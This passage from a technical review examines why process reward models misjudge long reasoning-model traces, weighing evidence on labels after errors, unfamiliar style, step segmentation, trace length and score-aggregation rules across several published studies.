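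The larger gap on Llama's solutions suggests that rollout labels depend on which model wrote the continuations. Yang and colleagues tested this by having both the Qwen and the Llama model label the same 1,000 solutions by rollout. The labels agreed on only 79% of the steps, and on fewer in solutions with more steps. Since a step is either right or wrong, one model must be mistaken wherever they disagree, so their error rates add up to at least 21%, and to more if both sometimes mislabel the same step.

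### What the later labels add

These results show that the new PRM is better. They don't show that the labels after the first error made it so, because the new PRM also learned from long traces by the same kind of model that it later judged. To separate the two, Yang and colleagues trained three PRMs on long traces with the same labeling method:

- One used all the labels.
- One used the same solutions but only the steps up to the first error.
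- One also stopped at the first error but had extra solutions, to bring the number of labeled steps up to that of the full set.

They then had each PRM choose among 8, 16, 32 and 64 solutions. The table gives the number of questions answered correctly.

| Test and number of samples | All steps labeled | Cut at first error | Cut at first error, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, 8 | 393 | 382 | 385 |
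| MATH500, 16 | 388 | 387 | 394 |
| MATH500, 32 | 393 | 388 | 396 |
| MATH500, 64 | 396 | 390 | 396 |
| AIME 2024, 8 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| AIME 2024, 16 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| AIME 2024, 32 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| AIME 2024, 64 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

With 64 samples on MATH500, first-error labels with extra data and full labels both score 0.792. First-error labels with extra data score higher at 16 and 32 samples, and full labels score higher at 8. Even without extra data, cutting the traces at the first error reduces the number of correct answers by only 1 to 11 out of 500.

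On the AIME problems, full labels score higher at every sample size. With 64 samples the scores are 0.233 and 0.167, a gap of two questions in 30. With about six right answers out of 30, a score would vary by about two questions by chance from one set of problems to another. The four rows are also not independent, since they all use the same 30 problems. Adding data to the truncated set lowered its score from six right answers to five, which should not happen if these counts were a precise measure.

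Yang and colleagues interpret the result as a gain in efficiency, since full labels give the same performance with fewer solutions. That interpretation is fair, and the gain is useful when long traces are expensive to produce. But a gain in efficiency is a much weaker claim than saying that standard PRMs fail because they lack labels on repairs. If that were the cause, the truncated PRMs should have done far worse, because they had no more opportunity to learn about repairs than a PRM trained on PRM800K.

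With 64 samples on MATH500, the PRM that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on PRM800K got 356 questions right, while the one trained on truncated long traces got 390. Labeling the steps after the first error added only 6 more. The labels for both weaker PRMs stop at the first error, so the 34-question gap between them has to come from something else, such as the kind of text, the labeler or the amount of data. Other baselines came closer to 390, with the PRM tuned on Math-Shepherd's data at 379 and the Qwen scorer at 388. The amount of data also matters. The PRM trained on all 1.7 million samples got 408, 12 more than the PRM trained with the later steps labeled, which probably used about 1 million.

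The truncated PRMs' success is more surprising because Yang and colleagues rank solutions by the score of the last step. A trace cut at its first error keeps its last step only if every earlier step was right. The truncated PRMs therefore saw almost no final steps labeled wrong, except where the final step was itself the first error. They still ranked wrong solutions low enough to nearly match the PRM trained on full labels, so they must have applied what they learned about first errors to the text after those errors. A PRM may need fewer examples of repairs than the label explanation assumes.

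However, the ablation measures only which answer a PRM picks, and Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs with very different abilities to find errors can do equally well at that. A PRM trained on truncated traces might reject step 5 of the example and still choose well, if most questions also have a correct solution that contains no error, or if it accepts the final step after rejecting the repair. Yang and colleagues did not report step-level scores for these PRMs or test them on the paired sets of error-free and self-corrected solutions that revealed the older scorers' misjudgments. That test would show whether the labels after an error affect how a PRM judges repairs, separately from which answer it picks.

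## Does unfamiliar text cause the misjudgment?

PRMs trained on long traces chose answers almost as well when their training data had no labels after the first error, so the kind of text in the training data may matter more than the labels. Standard PRMs learned from polished solutions, whereas a reasoning model's trace is full of restarts, lines that open with "Wait", loose layout and many small steps. A mismatch between the text a model learned from and the text it judges is called a *distribution shift*. On this hypothesis, a standard PRM misjudges reasoning traces because its training data included little text like them, whatever the labels were.

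*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) includes several models' solutions to the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. NuminaMath-7B, which writes ordinary solutions, pairs off the numbers in six tidy numbered steps and gets −50, but then adds 100 by mistake and answers 50. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also pairs off the numbers, then expresses doubt about its count of the pairs and tries a general formula. It drops the formula, which gives −3/2 instead of −1 for the first two terms, and ends with the correct answer, −50. A PRM that judged these solutions by how tidy they look would choose the wrong one.

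If the labels cause the misjudgment, a PRM should misjudge only the steps that come after an error, whereas if unfamiliar text causes it, the PRM should also misjudge long error-free traces. The paired sets that Yang and colleagues built are evidence against unfamiliar text being the only cause, since the Qwen and Skywork scorers accepted more than 90% of the error-free solutions. Both sets probably came from the same long-trace model, so these PRMs could handle its style when a solution had no errors. But error-free solutions probably also contain fewer restarts and second thoughts, which would make their text more familiar.

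### One scorer, seven models

Dontsov and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to guide seven models on three sets of mathematics problems. At each step the model proposed five continuations, each ending at the next blank line, and the program kept the one the reward model scored highest. Three of the models write long traces: Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, the Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The other four are mathematics models that write ordinary solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved, first with a single unguided sample and then with guidance.

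| Model | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B (reasoning) | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
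| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |

Guidance improved all 12 results for the standard models. It worsened eight of the nine results for the reasoning models by 0.7 to 4.6 points. Dontsov and colleagues report relative changes, with gains of up to 70% or 75% (they give both figures) and losses of up to 14%. The relative figures make the gains sound larger than they are. DeepSeekMath's 70% gain on OlympiadBench, for example, is a rise from 11% to 18.8%.

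The ninth result for the reasoning models doesn't fit the rest. With PRM guidance, the distilled Llama rose from 24% to 41.5% on OlympiadBench, one of the largest gains in the table, though Dontsov and colleagues write that PRM guidance consistently fails to help reasoning models. The figure may be a misprint, because it is the only one of the 21 guided results that beats the reported rate at which at least one of four unguided samples was right (32% here). If the figure is correct, a standard PRM can sometimes help a reasoning model a great deal.

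Limited room for improvement might explain why reasoning models benefit less from guidance in some cases, but not in all. On MATH500, one sample from Qwen3-8B was right 74% of the time and at least one of four was right 75% of the time, so choosing among its samples could not have added much. On MinervaMath, gpt-oss-20b started at 15% and had at least one correct answer in four samples 21% of the time, yet guidance lowered its score. NuminaMath started at 10%, with a four-sample figure of 20%, and guidance raised its score to 14.7%.

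Among the standard models, the scorer's familiarity with a model's writing doesn't seem to matter much. According to Zou and colleagues, the scorer was trained on data generated by the Qwen2.5-Math family, so if familiarity helped, Qwen2.5-Math-7B should have been the easiest model for it to guide. That model gained the least of the four on MATH500 and MinervaMath, although it was also the strongest and so had less room to improve.

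Reasoning models acquire their habits through reinforcement learning, and that training might itself produce text that a PRM can't judge. DeepSeekMath also went through reinforcement learning, but without a thinking mode, and it gained about as much from PRM guidance as any model in the study. Dontsov and colleagues conclude that the thinking is probably the critical factor. The distilled Llama learned to think at length by imitating R1's traces rather than through reinforcement learning, and guidance lowered its accuracy on two of the three problem sets.

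Still, the two models differ in many other ways. Running Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on and off would be a cleaner comparison, because the model's knowledge would stay the same, but Dontsov and colleagues ran it only with thinking on. Even this comparison would not isolate the effect of unfamiliar text, because switching on thinking also makes the trace longer and adds errors and repairs.

### Predicting the score from the early layers

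To find out why guidance failed, Dontsov and colleagues examined the internal workings of the scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which processes text in 28 layers. Each layer outputs lists of numbers, called *activations*, which the next layer takes as input. Early layers mostly carry information about which words and symbols are present, and later layers carry more about meaning.

A *linear probe* is a simple test of what a layer's activations contain. It predicts some quantity, here the PRM's score for a step, from a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation:

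$$\hat r = w^\top h_\ell + b$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\hat r$ is the predicted score. The researchers choose $w$ and $b$ to fit one group of steps and then test the prediction on others. The usual measure of success is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (r_i - \hat r_i)^2}{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2}$$

where $r_i$ is the true score of step $i$ and $\bar r$ is the average score. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average every time.

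Dontsov and colleagues took 12,000 steps from each model, fitted probes on 10,000 of them and tested the probes on the other 2,000. For standard models, $R^2$ was near zero in the early layers and rose gradually to a peak in the second half of the network. For reasoning models, it was already above 0.6 at the second layer and kept rising. The researchers infer that the PRM scores thinking text by shallow pattern matching.

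This is plausible, because two layers of processing are too few to establish whether a derivation is valid. But a score that can be predicted from surface cues can still be correct. For example, if lines that open with "Wait" tend to follow real errors, a probe could use the word to predict low scores that the preceding steps deserved.

The way the researchers divided the steps into fitting and test sets could also have inflated the result. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports about 112 blank-line segments per trace in a sample of 100 reasoning traces. At that rate, 12,000 steps would come from only about 107 traces, compared with 1,200 solutions if each had ten steps. Dontsov and colleagues don't say that they kept all the steps from a trace in the same set. If they divided the steps at random, nearly every test step from a reasoning model had many neighbors from the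 same trace in the fitting set. A probe could then do well by picking up the problem's numbers and symbols, if the PRM scores most of a trace alike. This would help the probe far less on standard solutions.

### Forty features for formatting

A probe measures how well a layer predicts the score, but it doesn't identify what in the layer does the predicting. Single numbers in an activation rarely have one clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small extra network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction, called a *feature*, will stand for something a person can recognize, such as an equation or a closing bracket. The standard SAE learns by minimizing

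$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |y_i|$$

where $x$ is the original activation, $\hat x$ is the version rebuilt from the features, $y_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using many features at once. Dontsov and colleagues fixed the number of active features instead, at about 60 out of 32,768. They trained one SAE per layer on 800 million tokens written by a Qwen mathematics model and DeepSeek-R1. At layer 15, the one they went on to study, the rebuilt activations captured 73% of the variance.

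They then looked for features that were more active on thinking text than on ordinary solutions, using the score

$$\frac{a_R}{a_R + a_S}$$

where $a_R$ and $a_S$ are a feature's average activity per token on reasoning and standard traces. A feature that is equally active on both scores 0.5. The researchers kept features scoring above 0.7, which means they were more than 2.3 times as active on reasoning traces. Fifty features passed. Ten of them concerned mathematics, for example one that is active on words such as "remainder" and "slope". The other 40 concerned whitespace, Unicode symbols, punctuation and similar matters of presentation. Dontsov and colleagues call this direct evidence that the PRM relies on style rather than mathematical content.

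This evidence is indirect because the features were selected for telling the two kinds of text apart. Layout is one of the main differences between the texts, so the selection was likely to pick up formatting features. The list therefore reflects the texts at least as much as how the PRM scores them. A useful comparison would be the 50 features most specific to ordinary solutions. If 40 of those also concerned formatting, the 80% figure would not show anything special about how the PRM handles reasoning traces.

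The check on held-out data has a similar limit. Dontsov and colleagues made 108 comparisons by pairing 9 sets of reasoning traces (three models on three problem sets) with 12 sets of standard traces. They used 72 comparisons to find the features and the other 36 to confirm them, but those 36 draw on the same 21 sets of traces. The check therefore confirms that the features separate these models' traces but doesn't test whether they would separate a new model's.

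SAEs may also favor formatting regardless of what the underlying network computes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features that were more active on reasoning text, then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the features became active. Their mathematical explanation is that a single feature can capture a cue such as "wait", which looks much the same every time, while reasoning takes many forms and would need many features, each adding to the training penalty. An SAE could therefore find mostly formatting features even in a PRM that also represents the mathematics well.

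The largest gap in the argument is that Dontsov and colleagues never switched a feature off to see whether the score changed. A feature can be active without having any effect on the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which the language model Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that a statistical method ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%. Across four models, where switching off a feature had some effect, linear probes correctly predicted the direction of the change in only 17% to 35% of cases.

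Song, Song and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on a PRM in *Causal Reward Adjustment*. They trained SAEs on the PRM and searched for features that were unusually active on wrong steps with high scores. They then averaged each step's score over different values of such a feature to remove its effect. Accuracy rose on grade-school and competition problems, and doing the same with randomly chosen features made little difference. The study used short solutions and focused on undeserved high scores. The equivalent test here would suppress the 40 formatting features and check whether correct repairs, such as step 5 of the example about numbers divisible by neither 4 nor 6, score higher.

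Dontsov and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one PRM. They also had no access to its full training data, so they inferred the mismatch from the PRM's behavior instead of comparing the texts directly.

### Changing the wording and keeping the mathematics

Another test of style's role is to edit a solution's wording and see whether its score changes. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found that rephrasing or padding standard solutions changed Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's scores by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. Dontsov and colleagues describe this same scorer as reliant on style.

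*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more mixed result for solutions by a Llama 3 model. Adding confident phrases such as "clearly" raised the PRM's score by more than a tenth for 13.9% of solutions, while adding redundant steps that restate or recheck earlier work did so for 47.6%. The correlation between score and correctness, initially 0.434, fell by 0.089 with the redundant steps and by 0.015 with the confident phrases. Reasoning models constantly restate and recheck their work, so the structure of their traces may affect the PRM's scores more than their vocabulary does. But the redundant steps made this PRM's scores too high, whereas the misjudgment of repairs involves scores that are too low.

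Neither study included text that takes back an earlier result. A PRM has probably met "clearly" in thousands of training solutions and "Wait, I counted them twice" in very few. To separate the wording from the repair, researchers could write the same correction in four ways:

| | Polished wording | Thinking wording |
|---|---|---|
| **No earlier error** | The 5 multiples of 12 are in both groups, so the total is 15 + 10 − 5 = 20. | Wait, is any number in both groups? Yes, the 5 multiples of 12. So 15 + 10 − 5 = 20. |
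| **Repairs an earlier error** | The figure of 25 counts the 5 multiples of 12 twice. The correct figure is 20. | Wait, the 5 multiples of 12 are in both groups, so I counted them twice. It should be 20, not 25. |

All four steps are correct, so a lower score in the right-hand column would be a penalty for style, and a lower score in the bottom row would be one for coming after an error. No published study seems to have made this comparison on a standard PRM.

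### Scoring the thinking or the final response

Zou and colleagues came closer to it by scoring a reasoning model's long thinking and its polished final response separately. The two deal with the same problem and normally reach the same answer, but differ in style.

The researchers started with 59,000 outputs from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model. They split the thinking in each output into steps at blank lines, scored the steps with four PRMs, and averaged each PRM's step scores. For each PRM, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the 1,000 outputs with the highest scores and tested the fine-tuned model on four sets of questions. They then repeated the procedure with the largest PRM, scoring only the final responses. For comparison, they fine-tuned on 1,000 random outputs and on 1,000 that people had chosen. The table gives the percentage of questions each fine-tuned model got right.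 GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 PhD-level science questions.

| Source of the 1,000 training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.7 | 20.0 | 68.4 | 34.8 |
| Math-Shepherd, scoring the thinking | 13.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 | 33.3 |
| Skywork 7B, scoring the thinking | 13.3 | 13.3 | 71.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen 7B, scoring the thinking | 26.7 | 20.0 | 73.2 | 39.4 |
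| Qwen 72B, scoring the thinking | 33.3 | 26.7 | 77.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen 72B, scoring the final response | 36.7 | 26.7 | 77.8 | 40.9 |
| Human choice | 33.3 | 33.3 | 78.8 | 41.4 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that existing PRMs are better suited to final responses than to thinking. The two rows for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen scorer differ in that direction, but only by 8 questions out of 743, or about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The difference is one question out of 30 on the 2024 AIME, none out of 15 on the 2025 AIME, 4 out of 500 on MATH500 and 3 out of 198 on GPQA Diamond.

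Summed over the four tests, the model fine-tuned on randomly chosen outputs got 419 questions right. Choosing outputs by the PRM's scores on the thinking raised this to 477, and choosing them by its scores on the final response raised it to 485. Scoring the thinking therefore gave a gain of 58 right answers, compared with 66 from scoring the final response, so this PRM gets a lot of usable information from the thinking, even though that text may be unfamiliar to it. Choosing by Math-Shepherd's scores on the thinking did slightly worse than random choice, with 410, but the thinking text may not be the reason, because there is no matching test of Math-Shepherd on final responses.

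The experiment also doesn't measure whether the PRM scores steps correctly. A training example may be useful because the problem is hard or the method is instructive, and a PRM's average score could track either. The thinking contains mistakes that the final response leaves out, so even a perfect PRM would score the thinking lower.

In a second comparison, the 72-billion-parameter scorer rated outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini on the same 1,000 problems. The two models' scores overlapped heavily for their thinking and separated more clearly for their responses. Zou and colleagues treat the overlap as a failure to tell good thinking from bad. That follows only if one model's thinking was better, and they give no independent measure of its quality.

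### Where one step ends

A PRM's input also depends on how researchers cut the trace into steps, so a scorer can face unfamiliar steps even when the words are familiar. *TRACES* (2026) lists four approaches and notes that the field has not agreed on one:

- splitting by token or sentence
- splitting at blank lines
- having the model insert markers as it writes, or splitting according to its uncertainty
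- asking a model to divide the text into steps

*ATTNPO* (2026) uses both blank lines and keywords to split a trace into steps. It starts a new step at phrases such as "First" or "Therefore" only if they follow a blank line, but always starts one at words such as "Wait", because those often introduce redundant checks.

How a trace is cut into steps matters because a standard PRM gives one score per step. If the trace is split at blank lines, a line like "Wait, let me check that" can become a full step, though it makes no claim that could be right or wrong. Under the minimum rule, a low score on that line would give the whole trace a low score. In the search that Dontsov and colleagues ran, the PRM might have had to compare such a line with a finished calculation. If it favored the calculation, the model writing the trace would lose its chance to check.

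Yang and colleagues object that blank lines break up single thoughts. They replaced every line break in about 2,000 long traces with a space, had a language model divide the text by meaning, and fine-tuned a Qwen model on the result so that it would mark its own steps. *StepWiser* (2025) describes a similar method, which trains a model to write in coherent chunks, and reports no loss in the model's performance. But both methods require retraining the model that writes the traces.

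Splitting a trace by meaning produces long steps. The table gives averages for the model that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned. Tokens per step is the first column divided by the second, and the last column is the number of words such as "rethink" and "reconsider".

| Problems | Tokens per trace | Steps per trace | Tokens per step | Reflection words per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school | 2,339 | 6.9 | 340 | 2.5 |
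| MATH500 | 5,376 | 13.1 | 410 | 5.7 |
| Olympiad-level | 8,150 | 17.8 | 460 | 8.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 12,908 | 25.8 | 500 | 12.0 |

Yang and colleagues compared 1,000 solutions from their training data with 1,000 from each of several older datasets. Their solutions had many more steps and more tokens per step. They believe this difference is a main reason older PRMs do worse on long traces, but the comparison shows only that the data differ. In their tests, the older PRMs also had to score steps much longer than those they were trained on, so some of the harsh scoring by Math-Shepherd's and Skywork's PRMs could be due to step length.

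Blank lines may also be a better guide than Yang and colleagues suggest, because most blank-line segments contain only one kind of mental step. In the annotations from *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, 82.2% of these segments contain one kind of step, about 16% contain two and 2% contain more. In the sample of 100 traces, splitting by sentence raised the share with only one kind from 73.2% to 89.0%, but it also increased the number of segments per trace from about 112 to 182. These figures don't address the complaint that blank lines cut one thought into several pieces, because each piece would still contain only one kind of step.

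Yang and colleagues ran the only direct test of segmentation. They took AIME traces from a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and split them once at reflection words and once at blank lines. The choice of rule changed each PRM's score by at most one problem out of 30. The three older PRMs got between 8 and 11 problems right. At most two of the ten candidate solutions to any problem were right, so choosing at random would have gotten no more than 6 problems right on average. All three therefore probably got some useful information from this unfamiliar text.

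The test was unlikely to show a large effect of segmentation, though, because Yang and colleagues rank solutions by the score of the last step, which ends at the same point in the text under either rule. Ranking by the lowest step score, or scoring each repair separately, would depend much more on where the steps are divided.

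## Does trace length cause the misjudgment?

Length could lower a PRM's scores in two ways. A step late in a trace may be harder to judge because it follows thousands of tokens of earlier text. A long trace's total score may also fall because it combines more step scores, even if the PRM judges each step as well as it would in a short solution. Fixing the first problem requires PRMs trained on longer text, while a different aggregation rule might be enough to fix the second.

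### Judging a step after thousands of tokens

The traces in DeltaBench, the annotated set from three early reasoning models, run from 180 to 13,246 tokens, so He and colleagues could compare scorers at different lengths. The critics, which read a whole trace at once, did worse on longer traces. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did well on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and much worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000. The PRMs' F1 scores hardly changed with length, but they were low at every length.

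He et al. attribute the steady scores to PRMs evaluating sections one after another instead of processing the whole output at once. That is only partly right, because a standard PRM still takes the entire trace up to that point as input when it scores the last section. The PRMs may rely mostly on nearby text, in which case the length of the earlier text would matter little. The scores also had little room to fall, since the six PRMs averaged an F1 of only about 14 out of 100.

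F1 could also stay steady while the scores themselves drop. DeltaBench uses one cutoff for the whole dataset, so a PRM that gave lower scores to every section of a long trace would flag more sections there. It would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms, and its F1 might barely change. DeltaBench therefore gives no sign that PRMs get worse at finding errors in longer traces, but it can't show whether they score those traces more harshly.

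Limits on training length are another reason to expect PRMs to misjudge long traces. Wang and colleagues trained Math-Shepherd on sequences of at most 512 tokens, while the long traces that Yang and colleagues collected average 5,376 tokens on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. At about 410 tokens per step, those traces exceed Math-Shepherd's training limit during the second step. Even the PRM that Yang and colleagues trained on long traces had a limit of 10,240 tokens, less than the 12,908 that their traces averaged on the 2024 AIME. They do not report how they handled longer traces at test time.

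Yet Math-Shepherd's scorer, despite its short training texts, did slightly better than the four other older or fine-tuned PRMs at choosing among 64 long solutions per problem, both on MATH500 and on the AIME problems, where the traces were longest. If traces longer than the training texts did serious damage to a PRM's scoring, this scorer should have done worst. It may have picked the right answers without following the argument, but even then, length would not fully explain its failure to judge steps.

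### Longer traces also contain more repairs

Yang and colleagues report that their PRM's advantage grows with trace length. They define the advantage as the PRM's accuracy when choosing among 64 solutions, minus the average accuracy of the five other PRMs. The table adds columns, calculated from their results, for the lead over the best of the five and the number of reflection words per 1,000 tokens.

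| Problems | Tokens per trace | Advantage over the average | Lead over the best | Reflection words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school | 2,339 | 0.4 points | −0.4 points | 1.1 |
| MATH500 | 5,376 | 6.0 points | 3.8 points | 1.1 |
| Olympiad-level | 8,150 | 7.1 points | 5.2 points | 1.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 12,908 | 8.0 points | 0 points | 0.9 |

They take the growing advantage as strong evidence that their method suits problems that need extended reasoning, but the lead over the best competitor disappears on the longest traces. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so 8.0 points is between two and three problems.

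The 0.4-point gain on grade-school problems may also be weak evidence about length. The other PRMs already chose a correct solution about 94.5% of the time, which left at most about 5.5 points to gain. As a share of the questions that the other PRMs missed on average, the new PRM's gain was largest on MATH500, at about a quarter, compared with about 13% on the Olympiad-level problems and 10% on the AIME.

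Even if the advantage grows, the table can't show why. Reflection words increase almost in proportion to tokens, so a PRM that handled length better would show the same pattern as one that handled repairs better. The problems also get harder from row to row. Separating these causes would take traces of equal length with different numbers of repairs, or traces with the same repairs and different amounts of other text.

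Shihab and colleagues came closest to the second design when they padded short solutions with redundant steps. The padding often raised the PRM's score, so extra length alone does not always lower it.

*CoLD* (2025) reports that PRMs also give higher rewards to longer individual steps, whether or not the reasoning is good, and proposes a way to remove this effect. Splitting a trace by meaning produces fewer, longer steps than splitting it at blank lines, so it could raise a PRM's scores without any change in the mathematics.

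### Combining many scores

Suppose a PRM gives the six steps about numbers divisible by neither 4 nor 6 the scores 0.97, 0.96, 0.20, 0.30, 0.85 and 0.95. These made-up but sensible scores are low for the double count and the subtraction that depends on it, then high for the repair and the final answer. The table shows the results of applying four aggregation rules to this trace and two others. One stops after step 4 with the wrong answer, 35, and the other has 100 error-free steps, each scored 0.97.

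| Rule | Repaired, answers 40 | Stops at step 4, answers 35 | 100 correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| Product | 0.045 | 0.056 | 0.048 |
| Mean | 0.705 | 0.608 | 0.97 |
| Last score | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.97 |

The product of the step scores is higher for the wrong solution than for the repaired one. Every score is below 1, so each further step lowers the product, even a step that fixes the mistake. A trace of 100 steps that each score close to 1 therefore has about the same product as a short trace with a serious error.

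The minimum step score does not fall with every step, but it can never rise. A PRM scores each step without access to later ones. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that this suits guided search, but it also means that a repair at step 5 cannot raise the 0.20 at step 3. The minimum rule applies the weakest-link principle, which Jia and colleagues limit to reasoning without self-correction.

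With the mean, a repair can partly offset an error, but a single error barely lowers the score of a long trace. A 100-step trace with one unrepaired error scored 0.10 and 99 steps scored 0.97 has a mean of 0.96. That is far above the repaired trace's 0.705, even though the long trace may have the wrong answer.

Only the last score has no built-in penalty or bonus for length. Using it avoids the length effects of combining step scores, but the result depends entirely on the PRM's judgment after the whole trace, where any difficulty with reading long text should be greatest.

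### How false alarms accumulate

The scores above assume a PRM that never marks down a correct step by mistake. Suppose instead that it wrongly flags a fraction $p$ of correct steps, that its mistakes are independent of one another, and that one flag is enough to reject a trace. A trace of $T$ correct steps then passes with probability

$$(1-p)^T$$

When $p$ is 2%, an error-free trace passes 85% of the time if it has 8 steps and 13% of the time if it has 100. The middle column below uses 26 steps, the average for the AIME traces that Yang and colleagues split into steps by meaning.

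| Correct steps wrongly flagged | 8 steps | 26 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 96% | 88% | 61% |
| 2% | 85% | 59% | 13% |
| 5% | 66% | 26% | 0.6% |

To pass 85% of error-free traces at 100 steps, the PRM could flag at most about 0.16% of correct steps. The pass rate also depends on how researchers divide a trace into steps. Splitting the same trace at blank lines into 100 steps instead of 26 lowers its chance of passing from 59% to 13%, provided the PRM makes mistakes at the same rate on the smaller steps.

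Rejection also becomes less informative as traces get longer. Suppose a PRM with $p$ at 2% catches a real error half the time. At 8 steps, 85% of error-free traces pass, as do 43% of traces with one error. At 100 steps, the figures are 13% and 7%. Error-free traces are still about twice as likely to pass, but the PRM rejects most traces in both groups, so a rejection is almost no evidence of an error.

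The mistakes are not independent, however. A PRM that scores a notation or topic too low will probably flag several steps of the same trace and none in many others, so more error-free traces pass than the formula predicts. The Qwen scorer's results fit this explanation, or else a rule that ignores most steps. In the step test by Yang and colleagues, it rejected 2.8% of correct steps. If its mistakes were independent and one flag were enough to reject a trace, it would accept about 69% of error-free traces with 13 steps, the MATH500 average. In their direct test, it accepted 98% of error-free solutions. Those solutions may have been shorter, but even at 7 steps the formula gives only 82%.

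More likely, the last score decided the verdict, as the Skywork scorer's results also suggest. If so, false alarms could not have accumulated and can't explain why the three PRMs accepted fewer of the self-corrected solutions. Accumulation would be a poor explanation under the minimum rule too, because it lowers the scores of all long traces, whereas a self-corrected trace already has a low minimum if the PRM correctly marks down its error.

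Several of the other losses come from tests that don't combine scores. DeltaBench grades verdicts on single sections, and UniversalBench grades single steps. Accumulated false alarms matter more in tests that use the minimum or product of the scores, such as the comparison with majority voting by Feng, Chen and colleagues. But every candidate there was probably long, so the false alarms would have lowered all the scores and had a limited effect on the ranking.

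### Four kinds of verifier in 14 fields

Lee and colleagues make the fullest argument that step-by-step scoring fails on long solutions. They trained four kinds of verifier from the same base models. Two were classifiers, which output scores directly, and two were *generative verifiers*, language models that write out their checking before giving a verdict.

| | Judges the whole solution | Judges each step |
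|---|---|---|
| **Classifier** | ORM: one score for the solution | PRM: a score for each step, combined by the minimum |
| **Generative** | Generative ORM: writes a check, then answers whether the solution is correct | Generative PRM: writes a verdict on each step and stops at the first wrong one |

A generative verifier's score comes from the probabilities of its final word. The researchers sample $M$ separate checks of the same solution, 16 in mathematics and 10 in the other fields, and average

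$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{p_i(\text{Yes})}{p_i(\text{Yes})+p_i(\text{No})}$$

where $p_i(\text{Yes})$ is the probability that the verifier answers "Yes" at the end of check $i$. To train the generative verifiers, they had the reasoning model QwQ-32B write checks, and kept only those whose verdicts matched the known labels. They call this *consensus filtering*.

The models for mathematics were trained on PRM800K. The PRM classifier beat the ORM classifier at choosing among 16 solutions, and the generative verifiers beat both, with the generative ORM slightly ahead. These results agree with earlier work.

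The wider test used MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 categories, including law, psychology and mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 16 solutions to each of 5,750 training questions and up to 128 to each of 2,063 test questions, and a larger Llama model labeled the steps. The PRM classifier did no better than the ORM classifier, the generative PRM did worst, and the generative ORM did best.

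The ranking stayed the same when four other models wrote the solutions and when the researchers started from different base models. The generative ORM also led on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. On a medical and a legal test, it beat the generative PRM on one model's solutions and about matched it on another's. However, it takes about 0.057 seconds per solution, more than 100 times as long as either classifier, which takes 0.0005 seconds.

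### Does error grow with length?

Lee and colleagues give two explanations for the PRMs' results, length and noisy labels. Their argument about length starts from the product rule. Let $u_t$ be the true probability that step $t$ is correct given that all earlier steps are, so the probability that a solution is correct is the product of all the $u_t$. A PRM replaces each $u_t$ with an estimate $\hat u_t$. The error in the logarithm of its final score is then a sum over the steps:

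$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\log \hat u_t - \log u_t\big)$$

Let the random part of each step's error have variance of at least $\sigma^2$, and let $\gamma$ limit how far the errors at different steps can cancel out. Lee and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2\gamma)\,T$$

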